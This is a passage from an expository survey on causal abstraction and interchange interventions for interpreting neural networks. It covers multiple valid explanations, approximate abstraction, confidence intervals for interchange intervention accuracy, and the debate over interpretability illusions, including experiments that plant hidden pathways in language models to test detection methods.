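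None of the three lines of work met the full interchange criterion, which requires agreement for every base, every source and every combination of variables. The lookback study's method came closest. It specified a complete algorithm in advance, copied values from real runs and held some variables fixed while changing others, but it used only 80 pairs per test, a small sample of the possible stories. The Othello studies made equally precise predictions about outputs but did not copy values between games. DAS trained on swaps between real runs of the Mess3 network, but the posterior was the only variable.

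We could test the hidden Markov networks exhaustively, since Mess3 has 9,840 sequences of up to eight tokens, which make about 97 million pairs of base and source. A more informative version would use a process like the second one that Shai and colleagues studied, where two posteriors can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for a later one. We could swap two such posteriors, let the sequence continue, and check the later prediction. If the swapped part held only a prediction about the next token, the swap would not change the later prediction.

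The test would be harder to run on a transformer than on the two-door regulator, whose readings affect its action only through its memory. A transformer can attend to all its earlier tokens at every step, so it could rebuild the original posterior from them after the swap. The experimenter would also have to swap the activity at the earlier tokens across several layers, because no single layer holds the posterior during that rebuilding.

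## Whether the test singles out one variable

Even if part of a transformer responded to every swap as a posterior would, another variable might pass the same test. The *MetaOthello* experiments gave some sign of this problem, since directions for the wrong rules also worked. Whether passing the test supports the claim that a system holds a particular variable depends on which other variables would also have passed.

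### Rival models, duplicate locations and alternative codes

Two high-level models that describe different algorithms may both fit the same system. In the task of comparing two pairs, the answer is "same" exactly when an even number of the four inputs are 1. We can therefore also get the right answer by comparing A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, then comparing the two results.

Suppose a network copies its four inputs into a hidden layer and computes the answer from the copies in one step, by checking whether the number of 1s is even. After every swap, the network's answer matches the three-gate circuit's prediction if we group copy 1 with copy 2 and copy 3 with copy 4, and the rival's prediction if we group copy 1 with copy 3 and copy 2 with copy 4. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100% for both. For example, take the base (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source (0, 1, 1, 0). Swapping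 in copies 1 and 2 from the source gives (0, 1, 0, 0) and the answer "different", as the three-gate circuit predicts. Swapping in copies 1 and 3 instead gives (0, 1, 1, 0) and the answer "same", as the rival predicts.

The first hidden layer of the small ReLU network does not have this ambiguity. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both leave all four units at zero, although A1 and A3 match in the first input and differ in the second. The layer has lost the information required to compute the rival, so no map could recover the rival from it.

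One variable can also have several locations. If a regulator carries its belief unchanged through three layers, each layer passes the test for that belief. A network may spread a quantity over many units, so that intervening on any of several subsets is enough to change the answer.

Even when the model and the location are fixed, there may be several ways to interpret the values. The two-door regulator's tally of +2, 0 or −2 can stand for a posterior of 0.941, 0.5 or 0.059, or for log odds of 2.77, 0 or −2.77. The posterior and the log odds determine each other, so no swap could favour one over the other. Other interpretations discard information, such as taking the tally to record only whether both readings indicated the left door, or only whether at least one did. Neither of these can be a complete account of the regulator's memory, because the regulator acts differently at each of the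 three tallies.

### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common such ambiguity is by training networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Each network learned a logical function of two inputs, such as XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first input is true and the second false, or the reverse.

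They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They looked for subnetworks, usually called circuits in this field, that still gave every right answer when everything else was removed. They then listed the ways to read each remaining unit as a logic gate, given how its inputs had been read.
- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down an algorithm and looked for groups of units whose activity could be mapped to its intermediate values with an IIA of 100%.

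In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect subnetworks. They had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms in the algorithm-first search on this network. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 mappings in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped the denser subnetworks. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. The problem also occurred outside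 logic gates, in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced those layers' output.

These numbers overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, so a value that passes unchanged from one layer to the next adds to the total. The largest counts also come from the circuit-first search, which involves no swaps between runs. The tests are easy to pass, since two binary inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and source, each with a true-or-false answer. These problems don't undermine the central result that two different algorithms can both reach an IIA of 100% in one network.

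Méloux and colleagues see two reasonable responses. The first is to accept several explanations as long as each lets us predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. The second is to add stricter criteria. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more unit than an entirely different one. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all the network's states, with a causal justification for anything left out, as the full theory of causal abstraction does. They also recommend testing an explanation against several kinds of evidence.

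*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that whether an explanation is unique depends on the network, the interventions we consider, the explanations we allow and how we measure error. If too many explanations fit because we allow too many, we can allow fewer. If the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for its behaviour, we need more varied interventions. Considering fewer interventions cannot help, because every explanation that fitted perfectly before will still do so. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting them all instead of picking one.

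### Several locations in language models

Exhaustive searches are impossible in a large network, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, carried one out on groups of 12 units in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz selected 12 units for each question and copied their activity from a run on the first step alone, where the answer is "France". In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred "France" to "Paris". Copying the activity of 12 random units never had this effect.

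Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 units. Across the 28 cases, the smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight units. In 17 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the preference alone.

The models may not store "France" twice. The effect of a subset was roughly proportional to the sum of its units' separate effects, so many units may each shift the answer slightly, and half of them may be enough when the model's initial preference is weak. Consistent with this, separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where that preference was weak and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Copying the same units from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

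Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why the kind of intervention matters. Setting 12 units to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital by 27%, and zeroing the same units had a similar effect on new questions. But copying in their activity from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because that activity was nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these units, but the experiment gave no sign that they held information about any particular capital.

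Multiple circuits can also be interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by giving D after "A B C D … A B C". The symbols were drawn from common or rare tokens. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal states between common and rare tokens also worked.

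Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. Six of these transformers used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The differences between the 75 circuits therefore seem to come mostly from the extraction method, which has to choose among interchangeable connections. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, measured whether its own alternative circuits were functionally interchangeable and found that they were not.

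### Which actions count as setting a variable

Another way to protect a high-level model from rivals is to reject every experiment that would refute it. Suppose someone claims that the log of raw readings implements the two-door regulator's belief. Swapping the log never changes the action, but the defender replies that the swap did not set the belief, because a genuine change of belief would have changed the tally as well. If only operations with the predicted effect count as setting the belief, no experiment on the regulator can refute the claim.

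*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) proves that the same problem affects causal models in general. Under a natural rule, an action counts as an intervention on certain variables if it gives them the intended values or probabilities, leaves every other variable depending on its causes as the model describes, and creates no new dependencies. An action satisfies this rule exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts for the intervention. So every causal model that fits the passive observations also passes every experiment, even if its arrows point the wrong way.

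They illustrate this with cholesterol. Suppose expected heart disease is twice LDL minus HDL, and the two vary independently with equal variance. Observations then fit a model in which heart disease rises by half a unit for each unit of total cholesterol. A diet that raises only LDL, by one unit, raises heart disease by two units instead of the predicted half, which should refute the model. But under the natural rule, this diet does not count as an intervention on total cholesterol alone, because it also changes how heart disease depends on the total. A diet that raises LDL and HDL by half a unit each does count, and it raises heart disease by half a unit, as the model predicts.

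No small repair is enough. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that each look reasonable:

1. An action that behaves exactly like an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
2. No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
3. Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
4. An action that creates new dependencies between variables does not count as an intervention.

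Only the circular rule meets all four requirements, so we have to drop at least one. We could accept any action that sets the chosen variable correctly and changes its distribution, whatever else it changes, as long as it creates no new dependencies. The first diet would then count, and its results would refute the model. But a sensible model may also fail because someone's action changed two things at once. Or we could count only the simplest action that gives the variable its value, which requires a measure of simplicity that does not come from the model.

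Causal abstraction's intervention map determines which low-level interventions correspond to which high-level ones, but we still have to decide which actions count as low-level interventions. Using a more detailed model only postpones that decision. Jørgensen and colleagues regard artificial neural networks as an exception. Engineers build a network as a causal model with a known structure, so writing a number into a unit is an intervention on that unit regardless of its effects. Most systems, including brains, don't come with a known causal model.

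In an interchange test, we know what we did to the units, but whether we set the belief depends on the alignment map. If we choose the map by its results, the test becomes circular. Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses its map this way during training, but testing the finished rotation on new base and source inputs avoids the circularity, because those swaps can fail. An unrestricted map can match any algorithm for the task, so no result would count against the proposed causal model.

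### Choosing swaps that separate the candidates

If several models have passed so far, the most useful next experiment is one for which they predict different results. An example is the swap from "left, right" into "right, right", which separated the posterior model from the best-guess model. Suppose we add a third model, in which the two-door regulator's memory holds only the first reading. That swap cannot separate it from the best-guess model, because both predict that the regulator will open the left door. A source of "right, left" would separate them, because the best guess is still "left" but the first reading is "right". A source of "left, left" would not separate any of the three, since they all predict the left door.

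*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* turns this idea into a general procedure. It starts with every candidate that fits the observations and repeatedly runs an allowed intervention on which at least two of them disagree, by default the one with the lowest cost. After each intervention, it discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining candidates, of which there may be several, agree on every allowed intervention up to a set cost. If the true model was among the original candidates, all the remaining ones agree with it on those interventions. We can check the stopping condition without knowing which candidate is true.

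The researchers tested the procedure on the coloured digits whose ink colour always agreed with their numerical size. Each image had three digits. If the first was below 5, the network had to judge whether the second was 5 or more, and otherwise it had to judge the third in the same way. Each digit passed through its own small network, which ended in a single unit, so the researchers knew which unit to examine but not how much it depended on shape or colour. The allowed interventions changed a digit's colour or replaced the digit, and the penalty for changing the colour was the size of the change on a scale from 0 to 1.

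With a cost limit of 0.5 per intervention, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, with a total cost of 4.0. The total was 5.3 when interventions were chosen at random from those that separated some candidates, and 33.9 when they were chosen at random from all interventions. The researchers checked the result of each run against every allowed intervention. In all 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates, the remaining candidates matched the network's output probabilities to within 0.05.

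The guarantee fails without warning if the true model is not among the candidates. In three further networks, a separate component read the first digit and used it to select which of the other digits to judge, so setting the first digit's own unit had no effect. Every candidate wrongly included such an effect, and the procedure could not detect this shared error because it runs only interventions on which the candidates disagree. With a cost limit of 1 and direct changes to that unit allowed, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these.

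The same would happen if our three candidates for the regulator's memory were all based on the assumption that its log controls the action. So it makes sense to use some swaps on cases where every candidate leads to the same prediction. The method also depends on knowing where to intervene. These networks had one unit for each digit, but in a language model the researcher would first have to find an alignment map, and each alternative map would be another candidate.

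### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Another response is to check whether two networks share an interpretation without first deciding what that interpretation is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because one interpretation can fit many circuits and one circuit can have many interpretations, the paper compares families of networks instead of single circuits.

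The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour in question. It measures how well a linear map can turn one network's internal states into another's. The score is near 0 if each network is consistently closer to its own variants than to the other network. The score is near 1 if a network's variants are no closer to it than the other network is, in which case the two networks count as sharing an interpretation.

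The researchers first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Comparisons between different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and comparisons between sorting and counting scored 0.01. The method also separated the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models on the task of naming the recipient of a gift. Scores averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

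This could save work, since an explanation of a small model might also apply to a large one. But we cannot use it to determine which variable either model holds. Two regulators that store raw readings and look up the action in a printed table should score high, and we would still have to decide whether to describe their memories as readings or as beliefs.

### When several answers do no harm

Having several candidates is harmless if they agree on every intervention that matters for our purpose. The posterior and the logarithm of the odds always agree, so choosing between them is only a choice of scale. Duplicate locations for a belief are harmless if we want to know whether a network uses it, but not if we want to remove it by deleting one location.

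Some candidate variables are compatible because one summarises the other. A regulator that stores both readings in order passes the test for the two readings, and its memory as a whole passes the test for the posterior. Passing the test for the posterior supports the claim that the memory implements the posterior, but not the claim that the memory holds nothing else.

The posterior and the best guess are competing accounts of what the regulator's memory holds. When there is no sure payoff, either is enough to predict which door the regulator will open. But the claim that the regulator has a degree of confidence requires the posterior, because the best-guess model has no variable for confidence. Until an experiment distinguishes the two accounts, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the memory holds at least a best guess.

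The network that copies its four inputs poses a harder problem. Its hidden layer passes the test both for the relations within the given pairs and for those across them, and the two algorithms agree on every input made of 0s and 1s. With three kinds of object, they can differ. For a circle and a square followed by a circle and a triangle, comparing within the pairs gives "different" twice, so the answer is "same". Comparing across the pairs gives "same" for the two circles and "different" for the square and the triangle, so the answer is "different". The perfect scores on 0s and 1s give us no reason to expect either answer from the network, and we can say only that its hidden layer holds the four inputs.

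## How close the match must be, and on which internal states

Small networks built by hand can match a high-level model on every swap, but trained networks seldom do. Under the exact definition, a single failed swap rules the model out. That standard would also rule out most scientific models, since even the ideal gas law only approximates real gases. Researchers therefore measure how far a system departs from a high-level model. They must also decide which internal states the measurement covers, because a swap can put a network into a state it never enters on its own.

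### From an exact match to a distance

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, replaced the demand for equality with a distance. The researcher first chooses a distance d between high-level states. For each background condition u and allowed intervention i, the two routes from the low-level model L to a high-level result may now end in different places. The error is the largest gap between them:

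error(L, H) = max d(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i))), taken over all u and i.

If several maps τ_U could translate the background conditions, the definition uses the one with the smallest error. H is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if that error is at most α. When α is zero, this is the same as the exact definition.

Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose d, and the result depends on that choice. For the two-door regulator and the model in which its memory holds only a best guess, the worst-case error is 1, the maximum, if d is 1 whenever two actions differ. If d is instead the difference in expected reward, the worst case is a swap from "left, right" into "right, right" with the prize door as the goal. The regulator takes the sure 0.7, while the model opens the left door and wins with probability 0.059, so the error is 0.641.

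Measuring the match by its worst case may be too strict if that case almost never happens. When the background conditions have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average the distance over them but still take the worst intervention. Another version also averages over the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. For example, someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes that very unlikely. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) keeps the worst case and compares probability distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

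Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the mean, over a distribution of interventions, of a score that is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe it as one member of a family of measures, each defined by a similarity score for two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the scores.

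### What a score of 90% can hide

Suppose a network has 1,000 possible inputs, which make a million pairs of base and source, and 100,000 of the swaps fail. IIA is 90% however the failures are distributed. They might be scattered, so that each base fails with about 100 of its sources and the high-level model is fairly reliable everywhere. Or 100 inputs might fail as bases with practically every source, which makes the high-level model useless for those inputs but perfect for the other 900.

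The failures could also come from 100 sources that fail with practically every base. These can be detected with the measure that averages over background conditions and takes the worst intervention, treating bases as the background conditions and sources as the interventions. The measure is about 0.1 when failures are scattered and close to 1 when they come from bad sources. It does not detect bad bases, because each intervention still fails on only a tenth of the bases. A researcher can find bad bases by reporting IIA separately for each base. If some inputs spoil a swap whether they are used as base or source, about 5% of inputs are enough to bring IIA down to 90%, since 0.95² is roughly 0.90.

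The best-guess model's failures are all concentrated in cases where the source's readings conflict. It fails in every one of those cases and in no others, which gives an IIA of 68%. If we drew the four pairs of readings equally often instead of at their natural frequencies, IIA would fall to 50% with no change to the regulator or the model.

### One high-level value with several effects

Some mismatches arise because the state map merges states that behave differently, as total cholesterol merges LDL, which harms the heart, with HDL, which protects it. Suppose the risk of heart disease is 2 × LDL − HDL, in arbitrary units. Setting the total to 5 could mean an LDL of 3 and an HDL of 2, for a risk of 4, or an LDL of 2 and an HDL of 3, for a risk of 1. No single prediction fits both cases, and the best compromise, 2.5, is off by 1.5 in each. The mismatch depends on the outcome as well as the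 variable. As *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* points out, total cholesterol would be a sound variable for a disease that depended only on the sum.

Total cholesterol violates a requirement that Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the abstract invariance condition. Two low-level values may share a high-level value only if their downstream effects are the same when described in the high-level model's terms. The condition is hard to check when nobody knows the true low-level model, and any compression that discards relevant information violates it.

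Their remedy, the projected abstraction, keeps the coarse variable and treats the lost detail as chance. Setting the variable then means choosing at random among the low-level values that it covers, with the probabilities those values would ordinarily have, given their causes. In their example, two insurance companies sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under the first cheap plan and 0.1 under the second. Company 1 sells the first cheap plan four times as often as the second, and company 2 does the reverse. So if we set the plan to "cheap", a claim succeeds with probability

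- 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at company 1, and
- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 at company 2.

In the detailed model, the company affects the claim only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company still matters once we fix the plan as "cheap", because it carries information about which cheap plan the customer has. The coarse model therefore needs an extra arrow from company to claim. Xia and Bareinboim tested this with images of coloured digits that they reduced to "light" or "dark". A model without the extra arrow could not learn the right probabilities, while the error of a model with the arrow fell as the data grew.

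The same thing happens if we describe the two-door regulator's memory by whether it favours the right door. Tallies of +2 and 0 both count as "no", but when the goal is the prize door, the regulator opens the left door at +2 and takes the 0.7 at 0. The tally is +2 in 34% of games and 0 in 32%, so a projected abstraction predicts that after "no" the regulator opens the left door 52% of the time. But the readings determine whether the tally is +2 or 0. The coarse model must therefore include an arrow directly from the readings to the action, and its memory variable no longer mediates the whole effect.

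Beckers and colleagues would count the spread between tallies as error. A projected abstraction includes the spread in its prediction, so its probabilities can be exactly right even though it cannot predict single cases. But those probabilities are right only for the ordinary mix. A customer who could get only company 1's second cheap plan would succeed 10% of the time, not 74%.

### Whether to fit the exceptions

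Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether the high-level model could still be completely misleading about the network. One response is to refine the model until it also predicts every failure, but then nothing the system does could count as a mistake.

Suppose the two-door regulator miscounts "left, right" as +2 every time. The belief model is wrong whenever the source readings were "left, right", so its IIA is 84% at natural frequencies. A second high-level model includes the fault by giving its variable the value 0.941 after both "left, right" and "left, left", and its IIA is 100%. Under this second model the regulator makes no error, because it computes exactly the quantity the model assigns to it. Only the simpler belief model lets us say that the regulator misrepresents its evidence. It also shows that the repair is to correct the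 tally.

Harding's condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong is thus a reason not to pursue a perfect score. But this defence could protect any hypothesis if its supporters blamed the system for every failed swap. We can tolerate some failures of the belief model because we have a separate reason to use it. The regulator needs accurate beliefs to do its task, and it earns more when someone corrects its tally. If a swap fails and a correction would not improve the system's performance, the error is more likely to be in the model.

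Pîslar and colleagues take a middle course by applying different causal models to different inputs. They trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to test what each layer held. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In the layers between, every informative hypothesis matched imperfectly. The sum of the first two numbers matched better than the sums of the other pairs, probably because the network processes the numbers from left to right and cannot use the third while processing the second. The hypothesis that a layer held the total matched perfectly at every layer, but it is trivial because it doesn't specify how the network reaches the answer.

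Their method allows for a layer that holds, for example, the sum of the first two numbers on some inputs and only the third number on others. An algorithm assigns as many inputs as it can to informative models while keeping IIA above a threshold, and assigns the rest to the trivial model. The share of inputs with an informative model is the *strength* of the hypothesis. A researcher can then see how much strength the hypothesis loses for each gain in accuracy.

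Combining models helped most when the IIA threshold was high. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions. At a threshold of 100%, one pair of models together covered 75% of the inputs, while each alone covered at most 50%. Another combination covered 88%, though each of its members covered less than half alone. At a threshold of 80%, every single model covered all the inputs.

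The perfect scores should be discounted somewhat. The algorithm chooses inputs after seeing which swaps succeed, and it checks each model only on swaps among that model's own inputs, so some lucky successes will get in. Better evidence would be a rule, fixed in advance, for which inputs belong to which model, if it then held on new inputs. For the faulty regulator, the method would apply the belief model to three of the four reading pairs and leave out "left, right". That is accurate, but it no longer describes the fourth case as a mistake.

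### How precise the score is

Researchers usually report IIA as a single number from a sample of swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats it as an estimate of an average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, both of which the researcher has to state. Changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, swapping each high-level variable with probability 0.1 makes much milder changes than swapping each with probability 0.5, and a model may do well on only the first.

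If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, a simple interval extends

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

on either side of the observed score, where δ is the accepted risk that the interval misses the true average. For 95% confidence, a thousand random swaps give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. For scores that count only agreement or disagreement, an exact binomial interval can be tighter. If the 80 pairs of stories behind Prakash and colleagues' IIA of 100% were a random sample, the exact 95% interval would run from 95.5% to 100%.

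These intervals fail if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest one has a margin of about 9.5 points after a thousand swaps, more than twice as large. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, giving them less weight in the average so that the result still describes the original distribution. When Asiaee applied the method to abstractions of image networks and to circuits in GPT-2 small, some high scores held up, but some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

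A narrow interval around 90% could result from scattered errors or from total failure on a tenth of the inputs. Relying on it also means assuming that the swaps are informative.

### When a swap creates a new state

Every value in an interchange intervention comes from a real run, but the combination may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a layer of two units whose normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first unit's value from a source at (1, 0) with the second unit's value from a base at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They proved that enough swaps will produce a state outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the units. They also measured the states that three common methods, including a version of DAS,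 produce in language models, and all three departed from the distribution of the models' usual states.

A state that no ordinary game produces isn't always a problem. For example, if we copy the two-door regulator's tally from a "left, left" game into a "right, right" game, the tally is +2 while the log still contains "right, right". The regulator never reads the log, so this mismatch does not affect its action.

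Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more troubling case, which they call an interpretability illusion. It involves two directions in the internal state, one that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that could affect the output but stays practically constant on normal inputs. Swapping along either direction alone doesn't change the output, but swapping along a direction halfway between them can change it just as the hypothesis predicts.

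Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2·h2 + h3. Since h2 is normally 0, the output normally equals h3. The base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5.

| What we copy from the source | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
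| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| the coordinate (h1 + h2)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the coordinate is 0.71 on the base and 3.54 on the source. To raise it to the source value without changing the perpendicular coordinate (h1 − h2)/√2, we have to add 2 to both h1 and h2. The change to h1 has no effect, but the change to h2 adds 4 to the output, which becomes 5, exactly as if we had copied h3. So the coordinate varies because of h1, which doesn't affect the output, while the intervention works through h2, which the network never normally uses. If x is the regulator's count of its readings, h1 corresponds to the log, h3 to the tally and h2 to an override switch that nobody touches.

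Makelov and colleagues looked for the same illusion in GPT-2 small when it names the recipient of a gift. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names among the 3,072 hidden units of one processing block in layer 8. At least three quarters of the directions in that space cannot affect the block's output. They removed the ineffective part of the direction they had found and swapped along the rest. If the direction is genuine, most of the swap's effect should remain.

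| Swap | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the layer's output | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first column gives the average change in the log odds between the two names, so a value above 100% means the preference typically reversed. In the block, most of the effect depended on a component that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole block did not help. The direction in the layer's output kept nearly all its effect.

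### The reply

Five of the researchers behind DAS and two colleagues rejected the word "illusion".

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard such cases as a normal part of how networks spread information across units. They point out that normal activity usually varies in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will often have a part that has no effect.

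They apply the test to h3, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Removing its ineffective part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 would count as an illusion too. But they leave the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. The formula for swapping along a direction requires a length of 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because only one direction in this network affects the output. With either calculation, the test fails to distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one here.

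Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the small network, because rotating its hidden layer can swap the roles of the two directions. They think it is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix units from different components. This disagreement, much like the one over the circuit M*, is about whether a network's physical parts limit its variables.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The model does the task with 91.6% accuracy, so they take an IIA of about 4% to mean that the search found nothing. A large reduction in the model's preference can leave its behaviour unchanged. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the log odds halve but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a job, and that three components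 with an effect of this size could together flip the answer. The two groups agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found an IIA of about 70% in the output of layer 8 and 4% in the block.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and scored it on the same pair. A direction trained on one pair can just make the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues would require training a direction on many pairs and testing it on different ones.

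### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from normal states harmless if it does not affect the later computation, as with the regulator's unread log. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. The label also depends on the claim being tested. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the network normally uses a direction, but not the claim that the direction can control the output.

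They give an example in which a circuit answers "A" if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. Its normal inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit computes ReLU(a + b − c − d) from the four input values, which is zero for all four normal inputs. A common way to turn a B input into an A input is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the circuit answers "A". But the first two units are at zero, and only the third unit makes the sum positive.

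The change may also have no effect on the answer until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the circuit with a context signal that pushes it towards a third answer, "C". After the intervention, the circuit still answered "A" when the signal was weak, but switched to "C" at strengths between 0.75 and 1, which would not normally be enough to produce that answer. Testing only with weaker signals would miss this.

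To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues trained DAS to keep each swapped state close to the average of normal states that have the intended values. For the regulator with a tally of +2 and the empty door as its goal, the swapped state would be compared with the average state from ordinary "left, left" games with the same goal. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this extra objective a small weight reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In small artificial networks, the objective also helped the learned directions work on classes outside the training set. They caution that lower divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

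Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how reliably a swap can be judged by its distance from normal states. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which swaps had depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", swaps that succeeded only because of a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal states than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway can let a small change alter the model's choice, where the normal mechanism needs a larger one.

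DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, when the pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, DAS succeeded in 87 to 91% of swaps, and at least 90% of those successes got most of their effect from the pathways. A high IIA therefore does not rule out the illusion when a convenient hidden pathway exists, which weakens the argument that the illusion matters little because its IIA was low. When GPT-2 small instead had to choose between "is" and "are", at most about 7% of successes got most of their effect from the pathways. Penalising abnormal activity in later layers reduced this share to below 5% on the pronoun task, while DAS still succeeded in 87 to 89% of swaps.

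Planted pathways do not show how often natural ones occur. To look for natural ones, Liu and Chen restricted each later unit to its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions, including DAS, depended on out-of-range activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from both the direction it normally finds and the direction along which activity varies most. The answer then relied heavily on out-of-range activity in 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task. These 49 are only candidates for a wrong mechanism, because later layers may have reacted to the restriction itself.

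The check also missed almost all the successes that depended on planted pathways in which every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal. It caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80 to 94% when the planted pathways had out-of-range units. Its clean results in the other models are therefore little evidence that those models lack pathways with only abnormal combinations.

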